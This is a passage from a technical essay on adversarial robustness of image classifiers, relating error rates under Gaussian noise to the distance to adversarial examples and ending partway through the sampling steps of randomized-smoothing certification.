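An attacker chooses the perturbation instead of drawing it at random. By the dual-norm argument, the largest change in $g$ is about $\epsilon\|\nabla g\|_2$ in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, and about $\epsilon\|\nabla g\|_1$ in an $\ell_\infty$ ball. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) derive the same expressions for the loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, and point out that an attacker's changes to the input coordinates all push the output the same way,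 while random changes largely cancel.

So in the $\ell_2$ norm, the largest change is about $\epsilon/\sigma$ times the standard deviation under noise. With 100 noisy copies, the estimate of that standard deviation is typically off by about 7%.

The earlier linear classifier had 3,072 weights, each 0.01 or −0.01, and a margin of 0.5. The table compares how noise of $\sigma = 8/255$ and two attacks affect this classifier.

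| Change to the image | $\ell_2$ length | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 8/255$ | about 1.74 | standard deviation of 0.017 |
| Worst perturbation of the same length | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Worst perturbation of length 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

With $n$ inputs, noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, but its component along the gradient has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$. The rest of the noise moves the image in directions that leave the score unchanged. The worst perturbation of the same length lies entirely along the gradient, so its effect is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, or about 55 times for an image with 3,072 inputs.

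The variance is less informative about $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because the $\ell_1$ norm of a gradient can be anywhere from 1 to $\sqrt{n}$ times its $\ell_2$ norm. The earlier classifier that put all its weight on a single input is 55 times as robust in $\ell_\infty$ as the one with 3,072 small weights, but the two have the same variance, so this noise can't distinguish them.

Such extreme concentration is unusual. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, treat the single-input classifier as a special case. They show that if the weights point in a random direction, their $\ell_1$ norm is close to $0.8\sqrt{n}$ times their $\ell_2$ norm, or about 44 times for a CIFAR-10 image. In CIFAR-10 networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained with several methods, the average $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms of the loss gradient were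 almost exactly proportional. For networks with the same input size, the variance should therefore usually reflect $\ell_\infty$ vulnerability too.

### Noise that is only partly random

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the range between random noise and a full attack. Their attacker chooses the worst perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. With $m = 1$ the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line, and with $m = n$ it can move in any direction.

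A random $m$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional input space captures about $\sqrt{m/n}$ of the gradient's length, so an attacker confined to it has to move about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far to change the label as one who follows the gradient. In the linear example, the boundary is 0.90 away. Along a random line, the attacker has to move roughly 50, which is further than the distance from a black image to a mid-grey one. Control over 1% of the dimensions reduces this to about 9, so a disturbance can be almost entirely random and still be much more dangerous than pure noise.

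Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to curved boundaries, provided that a large enough ball fits against the boundary on either side. The ball's radius has to be at least $5n/m$ times the distance from the image to the boundary. For a random line through a CIFAR-10 image, $5n/m$ is more than 15,000. Measuring the curvature in all dimensions is difficult, so they plotted two-dimensional slices instead, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met.

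Their measurements are better evidence than the slices. They tested four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input dimensions. On average, the shortest perturbation they found was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. They also changed a photograph's label to "pineapple" by adding an invisible pattern of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The measurements do not include $m = 1$, the case of pure noise, where the proof requires the flattest boundary.

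### From an error rate to a distance

A tester can also count how often noise changes the label. Scoring a wrong label as 1 and a right one as 0 gives a variance of $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the error rate under noise. For a linear classifier, $\mu$ exactly determines the distance to the nearest error.

The error set of such a classifier is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary. Let the boundary be at a distance $d$ from the image. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that component is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Noise causes an error when the component exceeds $d$, so

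$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider the case of $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy point would be only 0.17 away, so an error at 0.23 would not be surprising. Ford and colleagues conclude that a flat boundary and a small error rate in noise are enough to explain adversarial examples, without a strangely shaped boundary.

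The formula also shows that robustness requires a very low error rate under noise. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with noise of $\sigma = 0.6$, the error rate has to be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. Such a rate is too low to confirm by random sampling.

Variance has a practical advantage here. In the linear example with $\sigma = 8/255$, the noise error rate is about $10^{-181}$, so a tester would never see an error. The standard deviation of the score is still easy to measure, and it gives the distance as

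$$d \approx \frac{\sigma \times \text{margin}}{\text{standard deviation}} = \frac{0.0314 \times 0.5}{0.0174} \approx 0.90$$

To get the same answer by counting errors, the tester would have to raise $\sigma$ to about 0.39, where the error rate reaches 1%.

### What holds for boundaries of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to error sets with boundaries of any shape. If noise around an image lands in the error set with probability $\mu$ below one half, the median distance from the noisy images to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, with equality for a half-space. The bound holds because, among sets with the same probability, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded by a fixed distance. For any classifier with an error rate of 1% under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error.

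The inequality limits the distance to the nearest error from noisy images, but not from the clean image. Suppose a classifier on 3,072 inputs is correct within a distance of 5.71 from a clean image and wrong beyond it. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a typical length of 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time. The typical noisy image is about 0.16 from an error, as the inequality requires, while the clean image is 5.71 from one.

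A low error rate under noise does not prove that errors are far away, either. If the only errors near an image fill a ball of radius 0.05 that begins at a distance of 0.1, this noise will practically never hit them, but an attacker only has to move the image by 0.1 to reach them. Getting a guarantee for the clean image from noise requires changing the classifier itself, for instance by having it take a majority vote over noisy copies of the image.

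### Do larger images make networks more vulnerable?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues asked how the gradient changes with the number of inputs. Networks usually start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs each unit receives, which keeps the signal's strength steady from layer to layer. For a single unit with $n$ inputs, a typical weight then has magnitude about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient grows like $\sqrt{n}$ while its $\ell_2$ norm stays at about 1.

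They proved that the same scaling holds at the start of training for a wide class of deep ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. Going from 32 by 32 pixel images to 256 by 256 multiplies the number of inputs by 64 and the effect of an $\ell_\infty$ attack by 8. The prediction variance does not change, because it depends on the $\ell_2$ norm. Comparing the variances of two networks with different input sizes would therefore be misleading.

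To see what happens after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels and trained a network for each size. The $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient still grew like $\sqrt{n}$, and so did vulnerability, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information, so the growth must come from the networks. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

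In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 images of the original size, the average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost perfectly across several training methods. This supports the first-order argument well, but only for small attacks, because the perturbations were limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, disputed that larger inputs necessarily make a network more vulnerable. They suspected that vulnerability still grew with input size after training because the networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used batch normalisation. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 112 pixels across and trained linear classifiers on them. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, accuracy was 53.9% for the original size and about a tenth of that for the largest. With weight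 decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, the classifier for the largest digits was as accurate under attack as the one for the original size, and its clean accuracy was only about 1% lower.

Galloway and colleagues attribute this to how weight decay rescales the loss. Another possible explanation applies to enlarged images. Each original pixel becomes a block of 16 identical copies, and differences between their 16 weights do not affect the score. Ordinary training leaves those differences at their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit, while weight decay shrinks them. If this is right, the result may not carry over to photographs whose extra pixels contain real detail. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found similar growth when they varied the resolution of genuine ImageNet photographs.

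Galloway and colleagues also compared networks with and without batch normalisation under Gaussian noise and a PGD attack. For the ImageNet figures, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five.

| Dataset and network | Batch normalisation | Clean | Noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | No | 92.6% | 83.6% | 27.1% |
| | Yes | 94.5% | 78.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | No | 87.9% | 79% | 52.9% |
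| | Yes | 88.7% | 73% | 35.7% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | No | 90.4% | 60.7% | 32.8% |
| | Yes | 91.5% | 65.4% | 22.0% |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, batch normalisation lowered accuracy under both noise and attack, as we would expect if it increased the gradient. On ImageNet, it raised this network's accuracy under noise but lowered it under attack. The noise had half the standard deviation of the pixel values, so it was probably too strong for a linear approximation to describe its effect.

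### When the link fails

**A large margin.** The variance measures how steeply the score changes, but the distance to an error also depends on how far the score has to fall. If the margin in the linear example were 5 instead of 0.5, the variance would be the same, but the boundary would be ten times as far away. Conversely, multiplying all the weights and the bias by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 and leaves every label unchanged. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, use a formula that includes the margin. For a linear classifier with two classes, the probability that noise leaves the label unchanged is

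$$\Phi\left(\frac{\text{margin}}{\sigma\,\|\nabla g\|_2}\right)$$

Scaling all the weights changes the margin and the gradient by the same factor, so it has no effect on this probability.

The variance of softmax probabilities can be low even when a model is vulnerable, because these probabilities hardly change when one class is far ahead. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one's score is 20 higher, and noise gives that lead a standard deviation of 1. The probability of the correct class stays within a few billionths of 1, so its variance is practically zero. But if the score is linear in 3,072 inputs, the worst perturbation of the same length as the noise lowers the lead by 55, which is enough to change the label. Measuring the variance of the raw scores avoids this problem.

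The variance of predictions under noise does not help if the scores themselves are flat, as in the defence that rounds the pixels, because weak noise rarely changes them. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which thresholds its pixels, is a related case. Ford and colleagues found that it performed worse under noise than an ordinary network, despite its resistance to small $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

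**Strong curvature.** If $g$ is quadratic and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, the variance becomes

$$V_\sigma = \sigma^2\|\nabla g\|_2^2 + \frac{\sigma^4}{2}\,\|H\|_F^2$$

where $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $H$. Noise also shifts the average output, by $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$. With thousands of inputs, curvature that is slight in every direction can add up to a large shift.

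Suppose that in the linear example, any perturbation also lowers the margin by 0.165 times its squared length. Noise with $\sigma = 8/255$ has a squared length of about 3, so this extra term lowers the margin by about 0.5 on average, which is the entire margin. The noise error rate rises from $10^{-181}$ to about one half, and the half-space formula then gives a distance of zero to the nearest error, although the true distance has only fallen from 0.90 to 0.74.

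The variance gives a better estimate here, but only by luck. The standard deviation rises from 0.017 to 0.022, which gives an estimated distance of about 0.73 to the nearest error. But the variance depends on the size of the curvature and not on its direction. If the extra term raised the margin instead of lowering it, the variance would be the same, but the classifier would make no errors at any distance.

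Curvature matters less when the noise is weak. For quadratic boundaries, Han and colleagues proved an upper bound on the linear estimate's error that grows with both the noise level and the curvature. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a related estimate stayed accurate at higher noise levels for networks trained with a gradient penalty, which they attribute to such networks being closer to linear. In *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem kept one ReLU layer exact and linearised the rest of the network. For LeNet, a small MNIST digit classifier, their formula still missed the sampled variance by a factor of about two for most classes. Part of that error may come from the formula's assumption that the inputs to the ReLU layer have zero mean.

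## How well does sensitivity to noise predict adversarial vulnerability in real networks?

The half-space formula converts a network's error rate under noise into a distance to the nearest error, but it assumes a flat decision boundary. Ford and colleagues tested it on five real image classifiers. Three were wide CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, one with ordinary training, one trained on PGD examples and one trained on noisy images. Mądry and colleagues had released the first two, and Ford and colleagues trained the third. The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images.

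For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then used PGD to look for the error nearest to the clean image, up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 1. If the decision boundary were flat, that error would be $2.33\sigma$ away. Most of the medians for groups of 50 images were close to this prediction. The network trained on PGD examples deviated the most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

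One CIFAR-10 image illustrates why the formula works. The network misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies of the image with $\sigma = 0.05$, and a typical copy was 2.8 away from the clean image. Ford and colleagues averaged many of the misclassified copies. The network misclassified the average too, although it was only 0.33 from the clean image. Averaging had cancelled most of the noise and left the small shift towards the boundary that the errors shared. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.12, and the half-space formula gives 0.11.

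The formula is less reliable if a tester counts errors of only one class. On a photograph of a panda, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of the copies, so the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack with no specific target class found an "indri" error at 0.024, about ten times closer than the predicted poodle error.

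Ford and colleagues also ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the maximum that the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality allows at that error rate. These distances can therefore grow much further only if the networks make fewer errors in noise.

### Why do small attacks succeed where much larger noise fails?

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report results that seem to suggest the opposite in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10 and two other datasets of small images. They attacked each image by moving it in a straight line along the gradient until the label changed. Then they tried 2,000 random perturbations of the same image, drawn from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the attack's length.

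If the boundary is flat and the noise is $k$ times as long as the distance to it, the chance that one random perturbation causes an error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. The table compares this limit with the median results for CIFAR-10 test images.

| Length of the noise, relative to the attack | Highest error rate per perturbation with a flat boundary | Attackable images with at least one error in 2,000 tries |
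|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $10^{-192}$ | 0.17% |
| 5 times | $3\times10^{-28}$ | 2.57% |
| 10 times | $10^{-7}$ | 40.57% |

Even when the noise was ten times as long as the attack, most perturbations left the label unchanged. In one example, 83 of the 2,000 perturbations changed the label of a cat image and 4 changed the label of an aeroplane image. On ImageNet, noise of this relative length caused at least one error on only 2.5% of the attackable images for a ResNet-50 network and 1.4% for a VGG19 network.

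These findings are compatible with those of Ford and colleagues, who studied much stronger noise. If the boundary is flat, noise that causes errors 1% of the time is about 24 times as long as the distance to the nearest error for a CIFAR-10 image, and about 167 times for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph. Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times the distance to the nearest error, where noise would cause almost no errors if the boundary were flat. An error can therefore be very close to an image even when thousands of much larger random changes don't change the label.

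Their CIFAR-10 networks made far more errors under noise than the limit in the table allows. With noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation, 2,000 tries should produce an error on at most about one image in 5,000, but they produced one on two images in five. This is probably because the attack searched only along one straight line, so it often missed closer errors. If the nearest error were 60% as far away as the one the attack found, a flat boundary would produce about one error in 2,000 tries. Curved boundaries could also add errors.

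Sutton and colleagues attribute the contrast between the effects of noise and attacks to the margin between the data and the boundary. In one of their models, each class fills half of a ball of radius 1, and the two flat faces point towards each other. In $n$ dimensions, a typical point is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from its flat face, and noise of a fixed length moves it towards or away from the boundary by a similar distance. If the faces touch, noise therefore keeps causing errors however many dimensions there are. If a fixed gap separates them, even a small one, errors from noise become exponentially rare as the number of dimensions grows, but an attacker still needs to move a point only a short distance to cross the boundary.

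### What can 700,000 random samples rule out?

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tried up to 700,000 random perturbations per image on ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and counted an image as a failure if any of them changed its predicted label. Adversarial attacks of the same $\ell_\infty$ size fooled the networks on far more images than the random perturbations did, except at large radii.

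Such a search can rule out only errors close to the image. If 700,000 samples produce no error, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 4 in a million. If the boundary is flat, the half-space formula then puts the nearest error at least $4.45\sigma$ away. But Gaussian noise on a 224 by 224 photograph has a length of about $388\sigma$, so the search has ruled out errors only within 1/87 of that distance. An attacker allowed to move the image as far as the noise does can search for errors beyond that range.

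More samples hardly help, because a tester would need about $4\times10^{23}$ error-free samples to rule out errors within $10\sigma$, which is only 1/39 of the noise's length.

### How closely must noise resemble the attack?

Rossolini also measured errors under perturbations between pure noise and a full attack. The method takes the direction $v$ of a successful attack, scaled to length 1, and draws Gaussian noise with mean $\kappa v$. It then rescales the result to the size of the original attack. At $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary noise, and as $\kappa$ grows it approaches the attack. Rossolini defines the directional perturbation risk as the share of these perturbations that cause an error.

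The reference value for $\kappa$ is the fourth root of the number of inputs, which is about 20 for ImageNet. At this value, the component of the noise in the attack's direction is about 5% of its total length. Rossolini chose this value because images that fail often under pure noise still tend to fail often here, and this relationship weakens quickly at higher values. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

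| Attack | Success rate of the attack | Errors under noise with $\kappa \approx 20$ | $\kappa$ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 135 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Rossolini's noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

At each step, the last attack averages the gradients at ten points sampled by adding noise to its current perturbation. It is slightly less successful than PGD, but noise only partly aligned with its direction causes nearly six times as many errors.

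Rossolini infers that PGD mostly finds narrow failures that are unrepresentative of random disturbances. Noise does almost never resemble a PGD perturbation, but the low error rate doesn't show that the failures are narrow, because a half-space, which is as wide as an error region can be, would produce it too. Suppose an $\ell_2$ attack of length 2 runs straight towards a flat boundary 0.2 away, a tenth of the attack's length, and everything beyond the boundary is an error. Noise with $\kappa \approx 20$ moves the image about 0.1 towards the boundary, give or take 0.005, so it practically never causes an error. At this $\kappa$, the measure mainly shows how many images have an error within about a twentieth of the attack's length.

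The comparison is even less equal in $\ell_\infty$, where the method scales the noise until its largest change is 8/255. The largest of 150,528 Gaussian values is typically about 4.6 times their standard deviation, so most pixels change by less than 2/255, while an FGSM attack changes nearly all of them by the full 8/255.

FGSM follows the gradient at the clean image, which is the best guide to small movements, and noise with $\kappa \approx 20$ moves the image only slightly in the attack's direction. PGD searches for the highest loss it can reach anywhere in the ball, and the straight line to that point may not be the shortest way out of the correct class. This probably explains why FGSM, the weaker attack, scores higher here. PGD's success rate is therefore a poor measure for ranking networks by their robustness to sensor noise.

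### Does training on noise protect against attacks?

If noise and attacks expose the same weakness, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that PGD training and noise training each increased both the noise level that the CIFAR-10 network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had more effect on noise tolerance, and PGD training had more effect on the distance.

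Noise training also generalises poorly to new images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of up to $\sigma = 0.15$ correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. With noise of up to 0.25, accuracy on noisy test images was 62.2%. Even with noise of up to 0.1, about 40% of the test images had a noise error rate of at least one in 1,000. If the boundary is flat, those images have an error within a distance of 0.31, which is inside the standard $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

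Sutton and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that noise training on CIFAR-10 had little effect on the share of images whose classification an attack could change, and that strong noise greatly reduced clean accuracy. Their weakest training noise had a length of about 3.2, comparable to Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.06$. After training with it, the average successful attack was shorter in all nine pairs of classes for which they report results. For aeroplanes against cars, the average length on test images fell from 1.25 to 0.69.

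The attack may be the reason noise training appears to have made these networks more vulnerable. It uses only the gradient at the clean image, which is more useful for finding errors when the network is smoother. A network trained on noise could therefore be easier for this attack to fool even if its errors are no closer to the image. Ford and colleagues used PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step, so their evidence that noise training helps somewhat is stronger.

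The mix of noise levels used in training also differed between the two papers. Ford and colleagues drew a new noise level for each image, anywhere from zero to the maximum, so their training data included nearly clean images. On ImageNet, training with noise of up to $\sigma = 0.4$ lowered clean accuracy by only 1.7 points, from 75.9% to 74.2%.

### Can noise expose a defence that only masks gradients?

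Noise doesn't use the gradient, so testing with it may reveal errors that gradient masking hides from PGD. Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise to test several published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had already broken, including JPEG compression, denoising, random resizing and using fewer brightness levels. None of them improved accuracy in the noise. A network trained on noise did much better, so the test could have detected an improvement.

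The designers could have checked accuracy in noise in minutes. I would treat a bad result as a reason to attack the defence harder, not as proof that it fails. For example, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists small $\ell_\infty$ changes, yet it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly in noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. A good result also proves little, because a designer can raise accuracy in noise by training on noise, which improves resistance to attacks only moderately.

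### Can noise pick out the vulnerable images?

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure whether errors fill 1% or 99% of its ball. Han and colleagues instead score each image by its average-case robustness, the probability that the network's label stays the same after random noise is added. Estimating this probability by direct sampling is slow. They needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image, which took 20 minutes for 50 CIFAR-10 images on a graphics processor.

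Their faster estimates replace the network with a linear approximation, for which they can calculate the probability almost directly. With more than two classes, one noisy image may lie beyond several boundaries, so adding up the chances of crossing each one would count that image more than once. They therefore use a joint normal distribution that accounts for the angles between the boundaries. One version uses the gradient at the clean image and took two seconds for the same 50 images. A more accurate version averages over five noisy copies and took six seconds.

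Images with low scores tended to have dull colours and objects that blended into the background, while those with high scores tended to be bright, with strong contrast. Han and colleagues trained a small network to tell the two groups apart, and it was right 92% of the time. When they grouped the images by softmax confidence instead, a network of the same kind was right only 58% of the time. This shows that the noise score reflects visible properties of an image, but not that it identifies the images an attacker could change most easily. Han and colleagues recommend average-case robustness for understanding and debugging models, and adversarial robustness for security.

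In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), Novak, Bahri and colleagues measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class probability with respect to every input. The Jacobian's overall size determines how much the probabilities change under weak noise, as the gradient's length does for a single score. Across thousands of fully connected networks, those with a smaller Jacobian tended to classify new images more accurately. The size of the Jacobian at a single test image also helped predict whether the network would classify that image correctly.

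Novak and colleagues' result concerns ordinary mistakes. They studied average sensitivity, and they point out that attacks use highly specific perturbations. They also found that the Jacobian of the probabilities predicted accuracy better than the Jacobian of the raw scores. But for attacks, the probabilities are the worse choice, because they hardly change when one class is far ahead. The best evidence that gradient size predicts the success of attacks is still the experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, which compared averages for whole networks at a very small radius.

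Rossolini's results show the same difference between noise and attacks. With $\kappa = 5$, close to pure noise, the images that failed most often were mainly ones the network classified with low confidence. With $\kappa = 50$ or more, many high-confidence images failed too. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning of failure under noise, but images classified with high confidence can still be vulnerable to attack.

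Noise variance also leaves out the gradient's direction, which matters when an attacker has to craft the attack on a different model. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) attacked one version of a defended MNIST network and tested the altered images on six others. The more closely two versions' gradients aligned, the more often the attack transferred, with correlations of at least 0.99. They also trained pairs of networks to have parallel or perpendicular gradients. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. Both networks in a perpendicular pair could have the same variance under noise, and each could still be vulnerable to an attack designed against it.

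### Can prediction variance detect an attack?

A detector instead checks whether someone has already altered an image. Many detectors assume that an attack moves an image just across the boundary, so a little noise often moves it back. Such a detector adds noise to the image several times and flags it if the predictions vary too much.

This detector works against an attacker who stops just beyond the boundary. In the earlier example, the clean image is 0.23 from a flat boundary, and noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes the label of about 1% of its copies. If the attacker moves the image 0.24, about 46% of the noisy copies return to the original label, which is easy to detect. But if the attacker moves it 0.46, the image is 0.23 beyond the boundary, and again only about 1% of the copies change label. The detector then can't distinguish it from the clean image, and the attack still fits inside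 an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5.

Moving further into the error region can take only a short extra distance on real networks too. The CIFAR-10 error that PGD found at a distance of 0.12 had a confidence of 61.4%. Ford and colleagues raised this to 99% by moving the image another 0.07 in the same direction.

Using the variance of the raw scores does not solve the problem. For a linear classifier, this variance is the same at every input, so it cannot distinguish attacked images from clean ones. For a neural network it can vary, but an attacker who knows the detector can search for a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the variance below the detection threshold. If the detector draws fresh noise each time, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised defences.

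Another detector, MagNet, uses a reconstruction of the image instead of noise. As Adam and colleagues describe it, MagNet rebuilds each image with an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it), chosen at random from eight, and compares the classifier's predictions for the original and the reconstruction. Its accuracy was 80% against an attack aimed at one of the eight autoencoders, but its designers did not test an attack that averaged over all of them. Adam and colleagues expect such an attack to need only a trivial amount of extra computation.

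Adam and colleagues' own detector compares the classifier with a network trained to judge how similar images are. It raises an alarm if the two networks' probabilities for the classifier's chosen class differ by at least 0.4. The networks agreed on only 90% of images, so they can also disagree when nobody has attacked. The detector was designed mainly for large perturbations, because Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, had already shown that attackers could easily fool detectors with small ones. Any of these detectors can still catch an attacker who doesn't know about it, so a good score against standard attacks is weak evidence of security.

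### Which measurement answers which question?

Among networks with the same input size, the noise level that causes a 1% error rate is a fairly good guide to the distance of the nearest errors, and measuring it takes little compute. However, it tends to underestimate the robustness of networks trained on adversarial attacks and overestimate that of networks trained on noise. Ranking both kinds together therefore requires a strong attack, such as AutoAttack.

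Within one network, the margin divided by its standard deviation under noise is the best of these scores for ranking images by their distance from an error, because the variance alone ignores the margin. The evidence for this is mostly theoretical. Ford and colleagues' results also support it, but they are medians for groups of 50 images and hide much of the variation between individual images. Average-case robustness directly measures robustness to ordinary noise.

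Suppose a tester wants to rule out, with 95% confidence, any errors within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 from an image. If the boundary is flat, this takes about 10 million noisy copies without an error at $\sigma = 0.1$, but only about 480 at $\sigma = 0.2$. However, stronger noise also tests the network further from the image, where the boundary may have a different shape than it does close by. If the boundary bends towards the image in just a few directions, all 480 copies can keep their label even though an attacker can find an error well within 0.5.

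## Can stability under noise be turned into a guarantee?

It can, but the guarantee applies to a new classifier built from the original network. Randomized smoothing adds noise to many copies of an image, runs each copy through the network, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing that label.

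The network that labels the noisy copies is the base classifier, $f$. The smoothed classifier, $g$, returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose under Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr_{\eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,f(x+\eta)=c\,]$$

Let $p_A$ be the share of the vote that goes to the top class at $x$, and $p_B$ the share of the runner-up. The theorem states that $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

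$$R = \sigma\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}$$

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Bound propagation, by contrast, has to track the ball through every layer and loses precision as it does so.

### The worst case is a half-space

Suppose there are only two classes, and an attacker moves the image from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know the classifier labels a share $p_A$ of the old cloud as class A, but we don't know which parts of the input space it labels A, so we ask how small A's share of the new cloud could be.

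The shift makes points further along the direction $\delta$ more likely and points on the opposite side less likely. A loses the most votes if its region consists of the points whose probability falls most, which are the ones furthest back. That region is a half-space with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing makes this step rigorous.) After the shift, A's share of the vote is

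$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With more than two classes, the same argument limits how much the runner-up's share can grow, and $R$ is the distance at which the top class's lowest possible share equals the runner-up's highest possible share.

For $p_A = 0.99$, $p_B = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the radius is $0.1 \times 2.33$, or 0.23. If the attacker moves the image by 0.1, the top class still gets at least 91% of the vote. At 0.2 it gets at least 63%, and at 0.23 the guaranteed share falls to 50%.

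Cohen and colleagues credit Lecuyer and colleagues with the first guarantee of this kind, which used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory developed to protect personal data. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) obtained a larger radius with the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Its formula gives 0.19 in the example. The radius of 0.23 is the largest that follows from the vote shares alone, because for any longer perturbation there is a base classifier with the same shares whose smoothed version changes its answer.

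### Why the number is the same as before

The half-space formula for ordinary networks also gave 0.23 for an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$. That formula assumed the network had a flat boundary, so 0.23 is an estimate for $f$. It is a guaranteed minimum for $g$ because a flat boundary is the defender's worst case in the theorem.

The two classifiers can differ greatly. Suppose the only errors of $f$ fill the small ball described earlier, which begins 0.1 from the image. An attacker can easily fool $f$, but almost no noisy copies land in the ball, so the vote does not change.

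Smoothing can also make a classifier less robust. In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs, the classifier $f$ is correct up to a distance of 5.71 from the image and wrong beyond it. Moving the image by about 1.4 puts half of the noisy copies more than 5.71 from the original image. The smoothed classifier then fails, although $f$ would withstand a perturbation four times as long. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees robustness only up to a distance of 0.23 in this example.

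Cohen and colleagues show that for a two-class linear classifier, $f$ and $g$ are identical and $R$ is the exact distance to the boundary.

### Certifying from a finite sample

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
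3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
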